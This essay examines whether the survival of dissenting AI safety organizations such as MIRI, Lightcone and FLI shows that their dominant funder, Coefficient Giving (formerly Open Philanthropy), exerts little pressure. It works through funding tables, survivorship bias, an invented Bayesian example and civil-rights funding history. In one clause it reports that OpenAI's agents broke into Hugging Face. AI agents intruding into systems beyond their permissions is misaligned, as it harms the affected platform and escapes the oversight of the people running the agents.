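# Does the survival of dissenting AI safety organizations show that funder pressure is weak?

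## The argument from survival and the funders it concerns

AI safety organizations study or campaign about the ways advanced AI could cause large-scale harm. Most are nonprofits that live on donations, and most of the donated money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Because the field depends so heavily on this one funder, people worry that organizations will fit their research, their public statements and even their choice of allies to its preferences.

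People who doubt that funder pressure is strong often name organizations that went against the funder and survived. How well this supports their view depends on who paid for each organization's dissent and whether other organizations could have got the same money.

### The inference

Three organizations come up most often. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, campaigns against building superhuman AI. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field debates. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organized the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. All three are dissenting organizations, meaning that they openly pursued strategies the dominant funder did not favor, and all three were still operating in 2026.

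The argument says that if the funder's pressure were strong, an organization that openly defied it would run out of money or back down. MIRI, Lightcone and FLI did neither. The argument concludes that the pressure is weak, and that the many groups that never oppose the funder keep quiet because they agree with the funder or are focused on other things. People want this last conclusion because it uses what happened to a few organizations to reassure them about all the others.

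Funders' grants to dissenters are also evidence that their pressure is weak. In early 2026 Moskovitz himself gave MIRI $10 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), that gift, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and a $3.4 million fundraiser together roughly tripled its reserves. Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, had also supported MIRI through earlier disagreements. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy first, with $15.9 million in total, compared with $5.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. One of Open Philanthropy's senior AI staff wrote in late 2024 that it had funded hundreds of people who rejected major premises of its work, some of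 whom doubted that AI poses a catastrophic risk at all.

The argument's weak point is its opening "if", because an organization that defies its largest funder runs out of money only when nobody else will pay. With another backer, it can survive a good deal of pressure, so its survival reflects that backer's support. Looking only at survivors also leaves out groups that closed or that nobody dared to start. The $10 million gift came in 2026, so it could not have reassured anyone deciding in 2024 whether to speak up.

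### Who the dominant funder is

Moskovitz and Tuna set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, and they put its giving so far at more than $5 billion (*Our Story*). Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history, its employees worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). When it renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, it also turned each grant program into a fund that other donors can join.

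Other donors have begun to do so. Coefficient Giving (2025) counted over $100 million from them in 2024, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the 2025 figure above $200 million, out of more than $1 billion for all causes, so the couple still provided roughly four fifths. Their share of the AI money may be larger, since the two big pooled funds that other donors joined pay for lead-poisoning prevention and economic growth. But Coefficient Giving's AI staff also steer outside donors towards giving directly to AI groups, so the split within AI is hard to determine.

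Before Good Ventures money reaches a grantee, a Coefficient Giving employee investigates the organization and recommends a grant, and the donor then decides whether to pay. Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so it leans on the recommendation. Forbes India reports that most of the couple's giving goes through the foundation and through donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which a donor directs gifts), and that Coefficient Giving recommends almost all the grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists two other entities that can pay, a public charity and an "action fund" of the type that US law allows to lobby more freely. The investigating staff work for a separate company that makes no grants. Tuna chairs its board and Moskovitz sits on it, so money from other donors also passes through an organization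 that the couple help govern.

For years the distinction between adviser and donor hardly mattered because Good Ventures, by outside accounts, accepted nearly every recommendation. Then in 2024 it announced that it would leave several sub-areas, together accounting for less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It also had no plans to enter at least one area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, though it changed its mind in October 2025. An organization can therefore have the staff's support and still not get the couple's money. Money may also move without the staff. For example, MIRI credits its $10 million to Moskovitz by name and does not mention Coefficient Giving.

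### How much of the money it controls

Estimates compiled in mid-2026 from public grant lists and announcements put Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025. The next largest sum, about $60 million, went through Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives most of his AI safety money, granted about $35 million.

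| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| SFF | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Six smaller funders | $29M | $63M |
| Total | $554M | $1,793M |

Two of the six smaller funders have only one rough estimate each, $10 million and $3 million, so both columns include those same amounts.

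Coefficient Giving's share of the 2025 total is about 72% (400/554). It gave nearly seven times as much as Longview and more than eleven times as much as SFF. These figures roughly fit the claim in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that it spends at least ten times as much on AI safety as almost every other funder. Its share falls to about 56% in the 2026 forecasts.

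These numbers are rough. The rows overlap because some funders give through others. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot Impact, one of the small grantmakers in the table, and the initial funding for another, Lightcone Commons, comes partly from Moskovitz and Tallinn. The $400 million counts only published grants, and Longview's 2026 figure is double its total for the first half of the year. These problems make little difference to the 2025 result. Removing Manifund, a platform that passes on other funders' money, raises the share from 72% to 73%. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* also supports SFF's row, counting about $34 million to 89 organizations, 86% of it for AI.

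The 2026 forecast is much less reliable. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, warned in his March 2026 letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. If it stayed at $400 million while every other funder gave as much as forecast, Coefficient Giving's share would drop to about a third. Even that would overstate a dissenter's choice of funders, because the others include the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and would be an unlikely backer of a campaign to stop OpenAI from building its product.

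A funder's share of the whole field is also an imperfect measure. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* proposes looking at how far each grantee relies on the funder, and its author thinks that often no other funder could take over as majority donor if the main one left. Coefficient Giving concedes much of this. It describes itself and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, with blind spots that other donors could correct. It adds that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, and that it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts one for one to help them achieve this. A funder that wanted control would be unlikely to do that. But the grantees' wish for a cap suggests that they see dependence on one funder as a risk.

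### What counts as pressure

Funder pressure means any effect of a funder's known or guessed preferences on what organizations do, say or dare to start, whether or not the funder intends it. People use the term for at least three things, and the survival of dissenting organizations is better evidence about some of them than others.

A *condition on a grant* is the easiest form of pressure to see. The terms might, for instance, allow the money to pay for research but not lobbying. Both sides can read them, and a grantee who dislikes them can turn the money down. Berger's letter warns against fitting grantees into the funder's own vision "almost like subcontractors", so he at least considers this a real temptation.

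*Refusal or withdrawal of money* is harder to interpret, because a refusal may be an ordinary judgment of quality. Open Philanthropy's staff have said that they decline the vast majority of what they come across, often because another funder suits the project better or other work has priority that quarter. They also say that most of the outside guesses they hear about particular refusals are wrong. This is believable, since a funder that paid every critic for being a critic would spend its money badly, and an organization that has lost a grant has an obvious motive to blame its opinions rather than its work. Under the definition above, a refusal based only on quality is not pressure, though it can become pressure once other people misread it.

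Some signs help show whether a funder stopped because of the quality of the work or because of the donor's preferences. If it backed the same team for years and then stopped without any complaint about the work, quality is a poor explanation. If it left a whole category at once, as Good Ventures did in 2024, it probably didn't assess each grantee, although it may well have assessed the category. If the funder's own advisers wanted to continue, the decision reflects the donor's preference.

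*Anticipatory adaptation* means changing plans, or never forming them, because one expects a funder to disapprove. It leaves no letter or rejected application, so it is hard to measure, as a dispute from late 2024 shows. Critics argued that Good Ventures had little interest in right-of-center AI policy work and that this drove founders away from such work. A senior member of Open Philanthropy's AI staff answered that other donors had millions of dollars ready for it, perhaps tens of millions, but that good proposals were scarce. Both could be right, because a founder who expects a refusal writes no proposal, and to the funder that looks like a shortage of proposals. A real shortage of capable founders would look the same.

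This kind of pressure can also be unintentional. In the public discussion of the 2024 withdrawals, Moskovitz accepted a report from Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, that his decisions had had a chilling effect among Open Philanthropy's staff, and said he had not intended one. An organization's survival after a refused grant shows that the refusal did not force it to close, but not whether other founders dropped their plans after hearing about the refusal.

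### What counts as dissent

Dissent here means disagreement with the dominant funder's own strategy, so criticizing AI companies does not by itself count. Redwood Research was one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a grant of about $36 million from Coefficient Giving. How much dissent harms an organization probably depends on the subject.

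Funders probably risk least when they support groups that disagree with them about *research approach*. A funder can doubt that a line of mathematics will pay off and still fund some of it as a hedge, and Coefficient Giving describes its own AI giving as spread across many bets. If the work fails, the funder loses little beyond the grant.

*Public advocacy for halting AI*, by contrast, can embarrass a funder in front of the governments and companies it hopes to influence. It also falls outside what Open Philanthropy mostly funded, which its staff described as training people and building basic knowledge, not campaigning for particular measures. A halt campaign could therefore go unfunded even if everyone at the funder admired it. The couple's stake in the AI company Anthropic is a further complication. Moskovitz invested in 2021, and Forbes India estimated the stake at $500 million in November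 2025. Tuna told the magazine that they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early that year, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

Funders and grantees can also disagree over *whom to associate with*: which thinkers to host, which political party to work with, which unpopular ideas to give room to. In these disputes the quality of the work may matter little. Moskovitz explained the 2024 exits partly by the energy it takes him to stand behind grants he lacks conviction about, and a better research record does not reduce that energy. The grants MIRI received for years during a dispute over research are therefore poor evidence of what a grantee risks in a dispute over associates.

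The cases that can test the inference differ in the kind of dissent and in who paid:

- MIRI took the dominant funder's grants while disagreeing with it, then turned to campaigning and received Moskovitz's $10 million, which makes it the inference's best case.
- Lightcone Infrastructure lost Good Ventures' support in 2024 and kept going, so it is possible to see what replaced the money.
- FLI received a very large gift from Buterin, and its dissent shows what a patron (a wealthy donor, other than the dominant funder, who can cover much of a budget alone) makes possible.
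- The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, closed, and a list made up only of survivors would miss it.
- Groups with no wealthy patron are the nearest thing to a test of whether the survivors' route was open to anyone else.

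## What surviving dissenters can and cannot show

The argument from survival relies on organizations that are still operating. Judging a whole group by the members that remain visible is an error called survivorship bias.

### Wald's aircraft

Abraham Wald was a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, which worked on problems for the US military. In the popular story, officers want to armor bombers where the returning planes have the most bullet holes, and Wald tells them to armor the places with the fewest. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the best-known details, and Wald's surviving memoranda contain no advice about armor. But Casselman also quotes a later note by W. Allen Wallis, one of Wald's colleagues, that confirms the reasoning. The military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes.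 Wald assumed, on good evidence, that hits fell evenly across the planes, so if the returning planes had few hits on some part, planes hit there had often not come back.

The Center for Naval Analyses published the memoranda in 1980 as Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability*. Casselman works through an example based on them. Of 400 planes sent out, 380 return, 320 with no hits and 60 with between one and five. Wald assumed that enemy fire had brought down all 20 missing planes, so the enemy hit 80 planes and a quarter of them were lost. Someone who inspects only the planes on the airfield sees 60 damaged planes that all got home, and might conclude that hits are harmless. If every hit is equally dangerous, Wald's method gives about a 15% chance that a single hit brings a plane down.

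The calculation depends on knowing that 400 planes took off, and the returning planes alone don't show that. Nobody has the equivalent number for AI safety organizations that disagree with their largest funder.

Hits landed on Wald's planes more or less at random, but organizations choose whether to dissent, and those that already have money from elsewhere risk less by doing so. Because of this selection into dissent, the survival rate of dissenters is weak evidence of how an ordinary organization would fare if it dissented.

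### Three filters before anyone is counted

Three things can remove a person or group that disagrees with the dominant funder before it becomes a surviving dissenter that people can cite.

Some dissenting organizations may never be founded. Someone who thinks the field needs a campaign that the funder would dislike might consider who else would pay for it, then take a job instead or start an organization with an agenda the funder is less likely to object to.

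A surviving organization's staff may disagree with its funder but publish only on other subjects, so to outsiders the organization seems to agree. Some of this silence has nothing to do with funders, since staff may prefer to argue in private or may not care enough about the disagreement to spend time on it.

Some organizations dissented openly and then ran out of money, as the Center for AI Policy eventually did. Like Wald's lost planes, they are missing from a sample of survivors. They are the easiest missing cases to trace, because a closed organization usually leaves a website, some publications and former staff who will talk.

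Adding the closed organizations back to the list still leaves out the founders and staff who kept quiet, and there may be many more of them.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up and describe no real organizations. We can use them to work out how much the survival of some dissenters should change anyone's mind about funder pressure.

Suppose that 100 organizations disagree with the dominant funder, and 10 of them have another backer. If funder pressure is strong, the funder's disapproval usually ruins an organization without another backer, and most such organizations know it. If pressure is weak, disapproval does them little harm.

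| | Strong pressure | Weak pressure |
|---|---|---|
| With a patron: dissent openly | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With a patron: dissenters that survive | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| No patron: dissent openly | 5 of 90 (6%) | 50 of 90 (56%) |
| No patron: dissenters that survive | 1 of 5 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| All: dissent openly | 15 of 100 (15%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All: dissenters that survive | 10 of 15 (67%) | 49 of 60 (82%) |
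| Dissenters that close | 5 | 11 |

An organization without a patron has a 20% chance of surviving its dissent in the strong-pressure world and an 80% chance in the weak-pressure world. The overall survival rates of dissenters differ much less, 67% against 82%, because two thirds of the dissenters in the strong-pressure world have patrons. The number of closures is misleading, since more dissenters close under weak pressure (11) than under strong pressure (5). This happens only because more organizations dare to dissent when pressure is weak.

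Most people who make the argument from survival don't have even these totals. They know that a few dissenters survived. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the value of that observation:

odds of weak pressure after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under weak pressure ÷ probability of the evidence under strong pressure)

Suppose someone starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely, then learns that at least three dissenters survived. Suppose also that each organization's survival is independent of the others'. In both worlds, ten organizations have patrons, and each of these has a 90% chance of surviving. The probability that at least three of the ten survive is therefore 99.99996% in either world, and counting the dissenters without patrons can only raise it. The ratio in the formula is almost exactly 1, so belief in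 weak pressure rises from 50% to about 50.00001%.

Now suppose we learn that at least three dissenters *without a patron* survived. Under weak pressure this is practically certain. Under strong pressure only five such organizations speak, and each has a 20% chance of surviving, so the probability that three or more survive is about 6%. The probability of weak pressure therefore rises from 50% to about 95%. Survival can be good evidence that pressure is weak, but only if the survivors cited had no patron.

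The example assumes that patrons protect their organizations equally well in both worlds, and one could object that this assumes the conclusion. Real patrons might follow the dominant funder, talk to the same advisers, or tire of an organization that nobody else will fund. Survival would then be stronger evidence of weak pressure, though perhaps not by much. If organizations with patrons had only a 30% chance of surviving in the strong-pressure world, at least three dissenters would still survive there about 81% of the time, and belief in weak pressure would rise from 50% to about 55%.

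### What would tell the two worlds apart

The survival rate of dissenters without patrons is useful evidence, but patrons choose whom to back. If they choose well, organizations without a patron may close more often because they are worse run, even if the funder has no influence. Comparing organizations of similar size and record would help, but the field is small and close matches are rare.

The share of disagreeing organizations that speak up matters more. In the example, among those without a patron, it is ten times higher if funder pressure is weak than if it is strong. Measuring this share would require finding out what organizations think privately, perhaps through an anonymous survey, and comparing that with what they publish. If the survey found a disagreeing organization with no patron that had also disagreed publicly, the probability that pressure is weak would rise from 50% to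 91%. If the organization had kept quiet, the probability would instead fall to 32%. Speaking is stronger evidence than silence because many organizations stay silent whether pressure is weak or strong.

An organization that secured a patron before dissenting took a smaller risk than one that dissented first and found a patron later. The second case is better evidence that dissenters could find funding, provided the organization couldn't have foreseen the money.

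Finally, if founders come forward with dissenting plans they had shelved when a new funder arrives, something had been holding them back. But more money brings more organizations of every sort, so the relevant evidence is a rise in the proportion that dissent.

### Three hypotheses

In the example's strong-pressure world, the funder's disapproval ruins organizations that speak out, and others stay silent because they expect disapproval. These two effects can occur separately, which gives three hypotheses about the real field.

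If funder pressure is weak, the dominant funder's disapproval does little harm to an organization, whether or not it has another patron. Dissenters would then survive at similar rates however they were funded, organizations would say in public roughly what their staff think in private, and the proportion of dissenters would not change much when a new funder arrived.

Funder pressure may be strong, with some dissenters surviving because a patron protects them from it. If so, dissenters with patrons should survive much more often than those without, and there should be organizations that closed after speaking up and failing to replace the money. Their accounts should show that they looked for other funders.

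If funder pressure acts mainly before anyone dissents, because organizations adapt to what they expect funders to want, there would be few dissenters without patrons. There would also be few closures, since the organizations most at risk from dissenting would never do it. The signs of this kind of pressure would be abandoned plans, private views that differ from public ones, and a burst of dissent when new money appears.

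Varying the invented numbers can show how different these cases look from outside. The 10 organizations with patrons stay the same, with 9 surviving, and only the other 90 change.

| | Weak pressure | Patron shield | Early pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patron: dissent openly | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| No patron: survive | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| All dissenters that survive | 49 of 60 (82%) | 19 of 60 (32%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
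| Dissenters that close | 11 | 41 | 2 |

Early pressure has the highest survival rate of the three, even though it silences 85 of the 100 organizations. Almost all the organizations that still speak out are ones that can survive doing so, so few dissenters close. A high survival rate among dissenters counts against the patron shield, at least if the list of dissenters includes those that closed. But it can't distinguish weak pressure from early pressure, and people who worry about the funder's influence mostly have early pressure in mind.

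The patron shield is probably also unstable. If 40 organizations without patrons spoke up and then closed, fewer new founders would try the same thing. Over a few years, strong pressure of this kind would turn into early pressure. Closures would become rare and the field would look calmer, even though the funder's behavior had not changed. One well-publicized closure might start this process, so a small number of closures is hard to interpret without knowing how many people heard about them.

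### Evidence from other movements

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that outsiders gain influence over an organization by controlling resources it needs. This influence grows the more the organization needs the resource, the more freely the provider can decide who gets it, and the fewer other sources there are.

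On this account, a patron matters because an organization with two willing backers can refuse either of them. The theory therefore predicts that the dominant funder's influence will vary greatly from one organization to another, even if it treats them all alike. This fits the patron shield, and it also fits early pressure if founders work out their own position in advance. The theory is less useful for explaining whether a funder uses its influence. Much of it also concerns business firms, which can escape dependence in ways a nonprofit can't, such as merging with a difficult supplier.

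#### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The political scientist Megan Ming Francis has argued in detail that a funder redirected a movement. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), she coined the term *movement capture* for the process in which private funders use their money to influence the decisions of civil rights organizations. She thinks funders have the most leverage when an organization is young and funders are scarce, or when its finances are unstable.

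Francis studied the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading American civil rights organization of the early twentieth century. In its early decades, the NAACP campaigned mainly against lynching and mob violence. Francis coded the minutes of its board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and found that racial violence received the most attention in every year up to 1931. After that, attention to education rose sharply. The NAACP went on to fight the lawsuits that led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools.

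Between those two periods, the American Fund for Public Service made a large grant. It was known as the Garland Fund after Charles Garland, the heir who endowed it. Garland had told the directors not to control the policy of any group they supported, and at first the fund only responded to applications. Its early grants to the NAACP, in 1922 and 1923, paid for anti-lynching publicity. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the fund's board, advised it to continue that work and put school funding last among his five recommendations.

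In May 1929 the fund stopped accepting applications and began to design projects itself. A draft plan that year set aside $10,000 for work on lynching, the smallest item in a budget of around $300,000. The final plan of 1930 offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, segregated railroad cars, juries and housing, and left out lynching. Francis quotes letters in which the NAACP's Walter White stalls, asks the fund's treasurer to say what he has in mind, and promises, "I will give you what you want". The board approved the plan by six to five. After the Depression shrank its assets, the fund cut the budget to $10,000, and the NAACP's lawyer concentrated what was left on education.

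Nothing in this story threatened the NAACP's survival, and it went on to win one of the most famous cases in American law. An observer who judged the fund's influence by whether the NAACP survived would have seen no influence. The NAACP had also dissented very little in public. Francis found the evidence in private letters and minutes nearly ninety years later.

Other historians read the same events differently. Francis and the legal historian John Fabian Witt debated the point in a joint exchange, "Movement Capture or Movement Strategy?", which was announced in Legal History Blog's *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020). Witt thinks the NAACP's leaders were pursuing a strategy of their own. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)* (2025), he says the litigation grew out of the movement's debates in the 1920s about how to organize Black and white workers together.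 On his account, Johnson and White deliberately tied Black interests to those of white labor in a country that was almost 90% white.

Adams (2025), in *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*, quotes a passage from Witt's book that supports him, in which Johnson and White tell the fund that giving more money to labor organizations would achieve little while Black workers didn't dare to organize, and propose a campaign that the NAACP would run. Because Johnson also sat on the three-person committee that drew up the fund's plans, it is hard to separate his advice to the fund from the fund's demands on his organization.

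Francis concedes that the NAACP had practical reasons to pursue the available funding, but she thinks that explanation is incomplete because it ignores the racial hierarchy between a white-run fund and Black leaders. She also notes that the NAACP never dropped its anti-lynching work and kept lobbying Congress. Her reading of White's delay in answering letters as deliberate resistance is plausible, but he may have had other reasons. Her strongest evidence is the sequence of events: Johnson's priorities of 1924, the fund's change of policy in 1929, and the disappearance of lynching from the plan a year later. This sequence shows that the fund's preferences affected the program, but how much the leaders minded is less certain.

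The case is also a poor match for AI safety in the kind of pressure involved. The Garland Fund steered the NAACP by offering money for a particular program, whereas concerns about AI safety's dominant funder are mostly about what it refuses to fund and what people expect it to refuse.

#### Money for moderates

In a 1986 article, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied the whole civil rights movement using newspaper reports of protests and data on funding. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides summarizing the article, they found that protest came first and outside money followed. Funders favored the more moderate organizations, increasingly so after the mid-1960s, and this steered organizations toward moderation. Funding declined after 1973, once disruption had declined.

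But they also found that funders gave grants to organizations they knew to be militant, apparently as real support, and the money didn't seem to distract the movement from the more militant Black Power agenda. This is the best support in this literature for doubting that funder pressure is strong, since it means that a funder can generally prefer moderates and still make sincere grants to radicals, so a few such grants are not evidence against the general preference. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, for example, could be sincere and still tell us little about how it treated dissenters as a class.

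According to the slides, a 1984 study by Herbert Haines found that funding for the civil rights movement as a whole, and for moderates in particular, rose between 1950 and 1970. Haines concluded that militancy by radicals had increased the money going to moderates. If something similar happens in AI safety, a campaign to halt AI might help more cautious groups raise funds while remaining poor itself. Looking only at whether the campaign survived would then miss its largest effect on the field's funding.

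The slides also cover Suzanne Staggenborg's research on pro-choice organizations. Professional staff tended to give these organizations formal rules and structures, which kept them stable in bad times. Professionalized organizations also shifted towards more conventional tactics. What helps an organization last may thus also make it milder, and some survivors may have survived partly by softening their dissent. Anyone who treats survival as a sign of independence should therefore also check whether the organization still holds its original position.

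Other work points in the same direction but doesn't settle how strong the effect is. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Erica Kohl-Arenas described how foundations repeatedly encouraged the farm worker movement to provide nonprofit services instead of pursuing radical politics. In *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, Olzak and Ryo found that the variety of goals and tactics among Black civil rights organizations depended largely on how many organizations there were, how much money the movement had and how often it protested. Their funding result concerns the total amount of money, but a field could have plenty of money and still get most of it from one source, as AI safety does.

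The civil rights movement also differed from AI safety in how its organizations began. In the pattern the slides describe, small local groups start the disruption and funding arrives later, so the dissent exists before foundations express their preferences. Most AI safety organizations need salaries from their first month, so a founder has to think about what funders want before the organization exists. Early funder pressure can therefore have more influence than it could in a movement of volunteers.

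## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: grants despite disagreement, then crypto gifts

MIRI did not need the dominant funder's approval to start, because it was founded first. According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, eleven years before Good Ventures existed. When Open Philanthropy first gave it money, in August 2016, its supporters' donations already covered most of its costs. In a post that year, MIRI reported that about $1.4 million of its $1.6 million income in 2015 had come from donations and $167,000 from grants.

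Until about 2022, MIRI and the funder disagreed mainly over how to do research. After that, MIRI campaigned to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its main source of money had already changed in 2021.

### A disagreement about research

In 2016 MIRI's researchers thought that only a small fraction of possible smarter-than-human systems could be aligned with human goals. They doubted that developers would end up with one of those systems by using the machine learning of the time, so they looked for more principled foundations in mathematics. Their Agent Foundations agenda included logical uncertainty (how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check) and reflective reasoning (how a system could reason reliably about computations like its own).

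Open Philanthropy's staff expected safety research to work best when it stayed close to cutting-edge machine learning. MIRI disagreed, and the staff examined its case closely before making the first grant. MIRI sent them five recent results, four of them in writing. Each written result was reviewed by two technical advisers from a panel of Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed some of the results. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day.

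In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers thought the combined output was about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. The staff therefore recommended $500,000 for one year instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap.

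They gave money anyway, partly because they distrusted their own assessment, since so few people were qualified to make one. They also thought that the field gained from having some people who expected standard approaches to fail, and that traditional funders were unlikely to support MIRI. So MIRI's dissent was part of the reason they funded it. But they also described MIRI as particularly well aligned with their own values, especially on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, so an organization that rejected those values would have had one less argument in its favor.

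MIRI's staff saw the write-up before publication and then answered it in public. MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable, but had more confidence than the reviewers in two of the papers, because those papers had led to a stronger unpublished result, logical induction, which is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. The two sides had been arguing openly since 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, later Open Philanthropy's executive director, published a critique.

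MIRI risked little by arguing with its funder. The grant was about a quarter of MIRI's $2 million budget, and MIRI held between $2.4 million and $2.6 million in reserve, enough to cover more than a year's costs.

The funder's staff believed that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem and might continue to do so. This reservation was a side issue in 2016, since MIRI's main work was research, but it became more important later.

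### Bigger grants, same doubts

A commenter on MIRI's 2016 Effective Altruism Forum post read the funder's review as close to damning. The commenter bet Carl Shulman, a researcher, $1,000 at even odds over whether the next review would be more favorable, and Shulman won. In October 2017 the funder recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget.

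Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase mainly to a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. The staff were still skeptical, given the balance of their advisers' opinions, but they now had a firmer basis for thinking the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. They also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because they had made several other grants in the area by then.

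The published reasons for the increase don't support the suspicion that MIRI earned it by moving towards the funder's view. MIRI had announced a second research agenda closer to machine learning in May 2016, but logical induction belonged to the older agenda, which the advisers had doubted.

The funder gave even less explanation for its next two grants. It awarded $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019, counting a top-up that November, and $7,703,750 over two years in February 2020. A committee set both amounts by combining its members' judgments, and each time the funder wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Over four years, its annual support rose from $500,000 to several million dollars while its stated doubts hardly changed, which is the best evidence in MIRI's history that the funder tolerated disagreement.

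The 2020 grant and the money still due from the 2019 grant together covered about 60% of MIRI's budget, a share sometimes attributed to the 2020 grant alone. Open Philanthropy states the amount of the 2020 grant but not its share of the budget. The 60% comes from MIRI (2020), which added about $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant to reach $4.38 million a year for two years. That implies a predicted budget of about $7.3 million a year, of which the 2020 grant alone would have covered about 53%. MIRI actually spent $7.7 million in 2020, and $4.38 million is 57% of that.

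When MIRI announced the grant, $1.46 million of it was supposed to come from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Karnofsky (2019) had presented Delo as a new partner in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, but a later update to the post withdrew this. Open Philanthropy dropped the plan after prosecutors charged Delo. It never received money from him, and Moskovitz and Tuna paid for the whole grant. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* still lists $6,243,750, exactly the total minus Delo's part. Either nobody updated the entry or the couple paid the rest through another account. Without Delo, MIRI depended on one couple for more than half of its budget.

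### Crypto money before the campaign

Two gifts in May 2021 ended that dependence. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor donated 3,001 MKR tokens, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available from 2025. Vitalik Buterin then gave 1,050 ETH, worth $4,378,159. The gifts totaled nearly $20 million, compared with the $14.6 million that Open Philanthropy had granted MIRI for general support in the previous five years.

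MIRI's accounts of the anonymous donor's earlier gifts conflict. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* says the same investor had given $1.01 million in 2017. *Transparency and Financials* credits the large gift to someone who gave in 2018 and 2021, and lists "a different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor" for 2017. In both accounts, the donor had supported MIRI for years before it turned to campaigning.

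| When | Who gave | Amount | MIRI's main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $0.5M, one year | Research |
| 2017 | Anonymous crypto investor | $1.01M | Research |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75M, three years | Research |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2.65M, two years | Research |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.70M, two years | Research |
| May 2021 | Anonymous crypto investor | $15.59M, released up to 2025 | Research |
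| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4.38M | Research |
| December 2025 | About 350 donors, with SFF match | $3.40M | Campaigning |
| Early 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2.9M | Campaigning |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10M | Campaigning |

MIRI (2025) says its focus on technical research ended around 2022. In 2024 MIRI published an updated mission and strategy, and readers soon debated whether all extra effort should go towards pausing AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence through an international agreement, and its governance team has drafted one.

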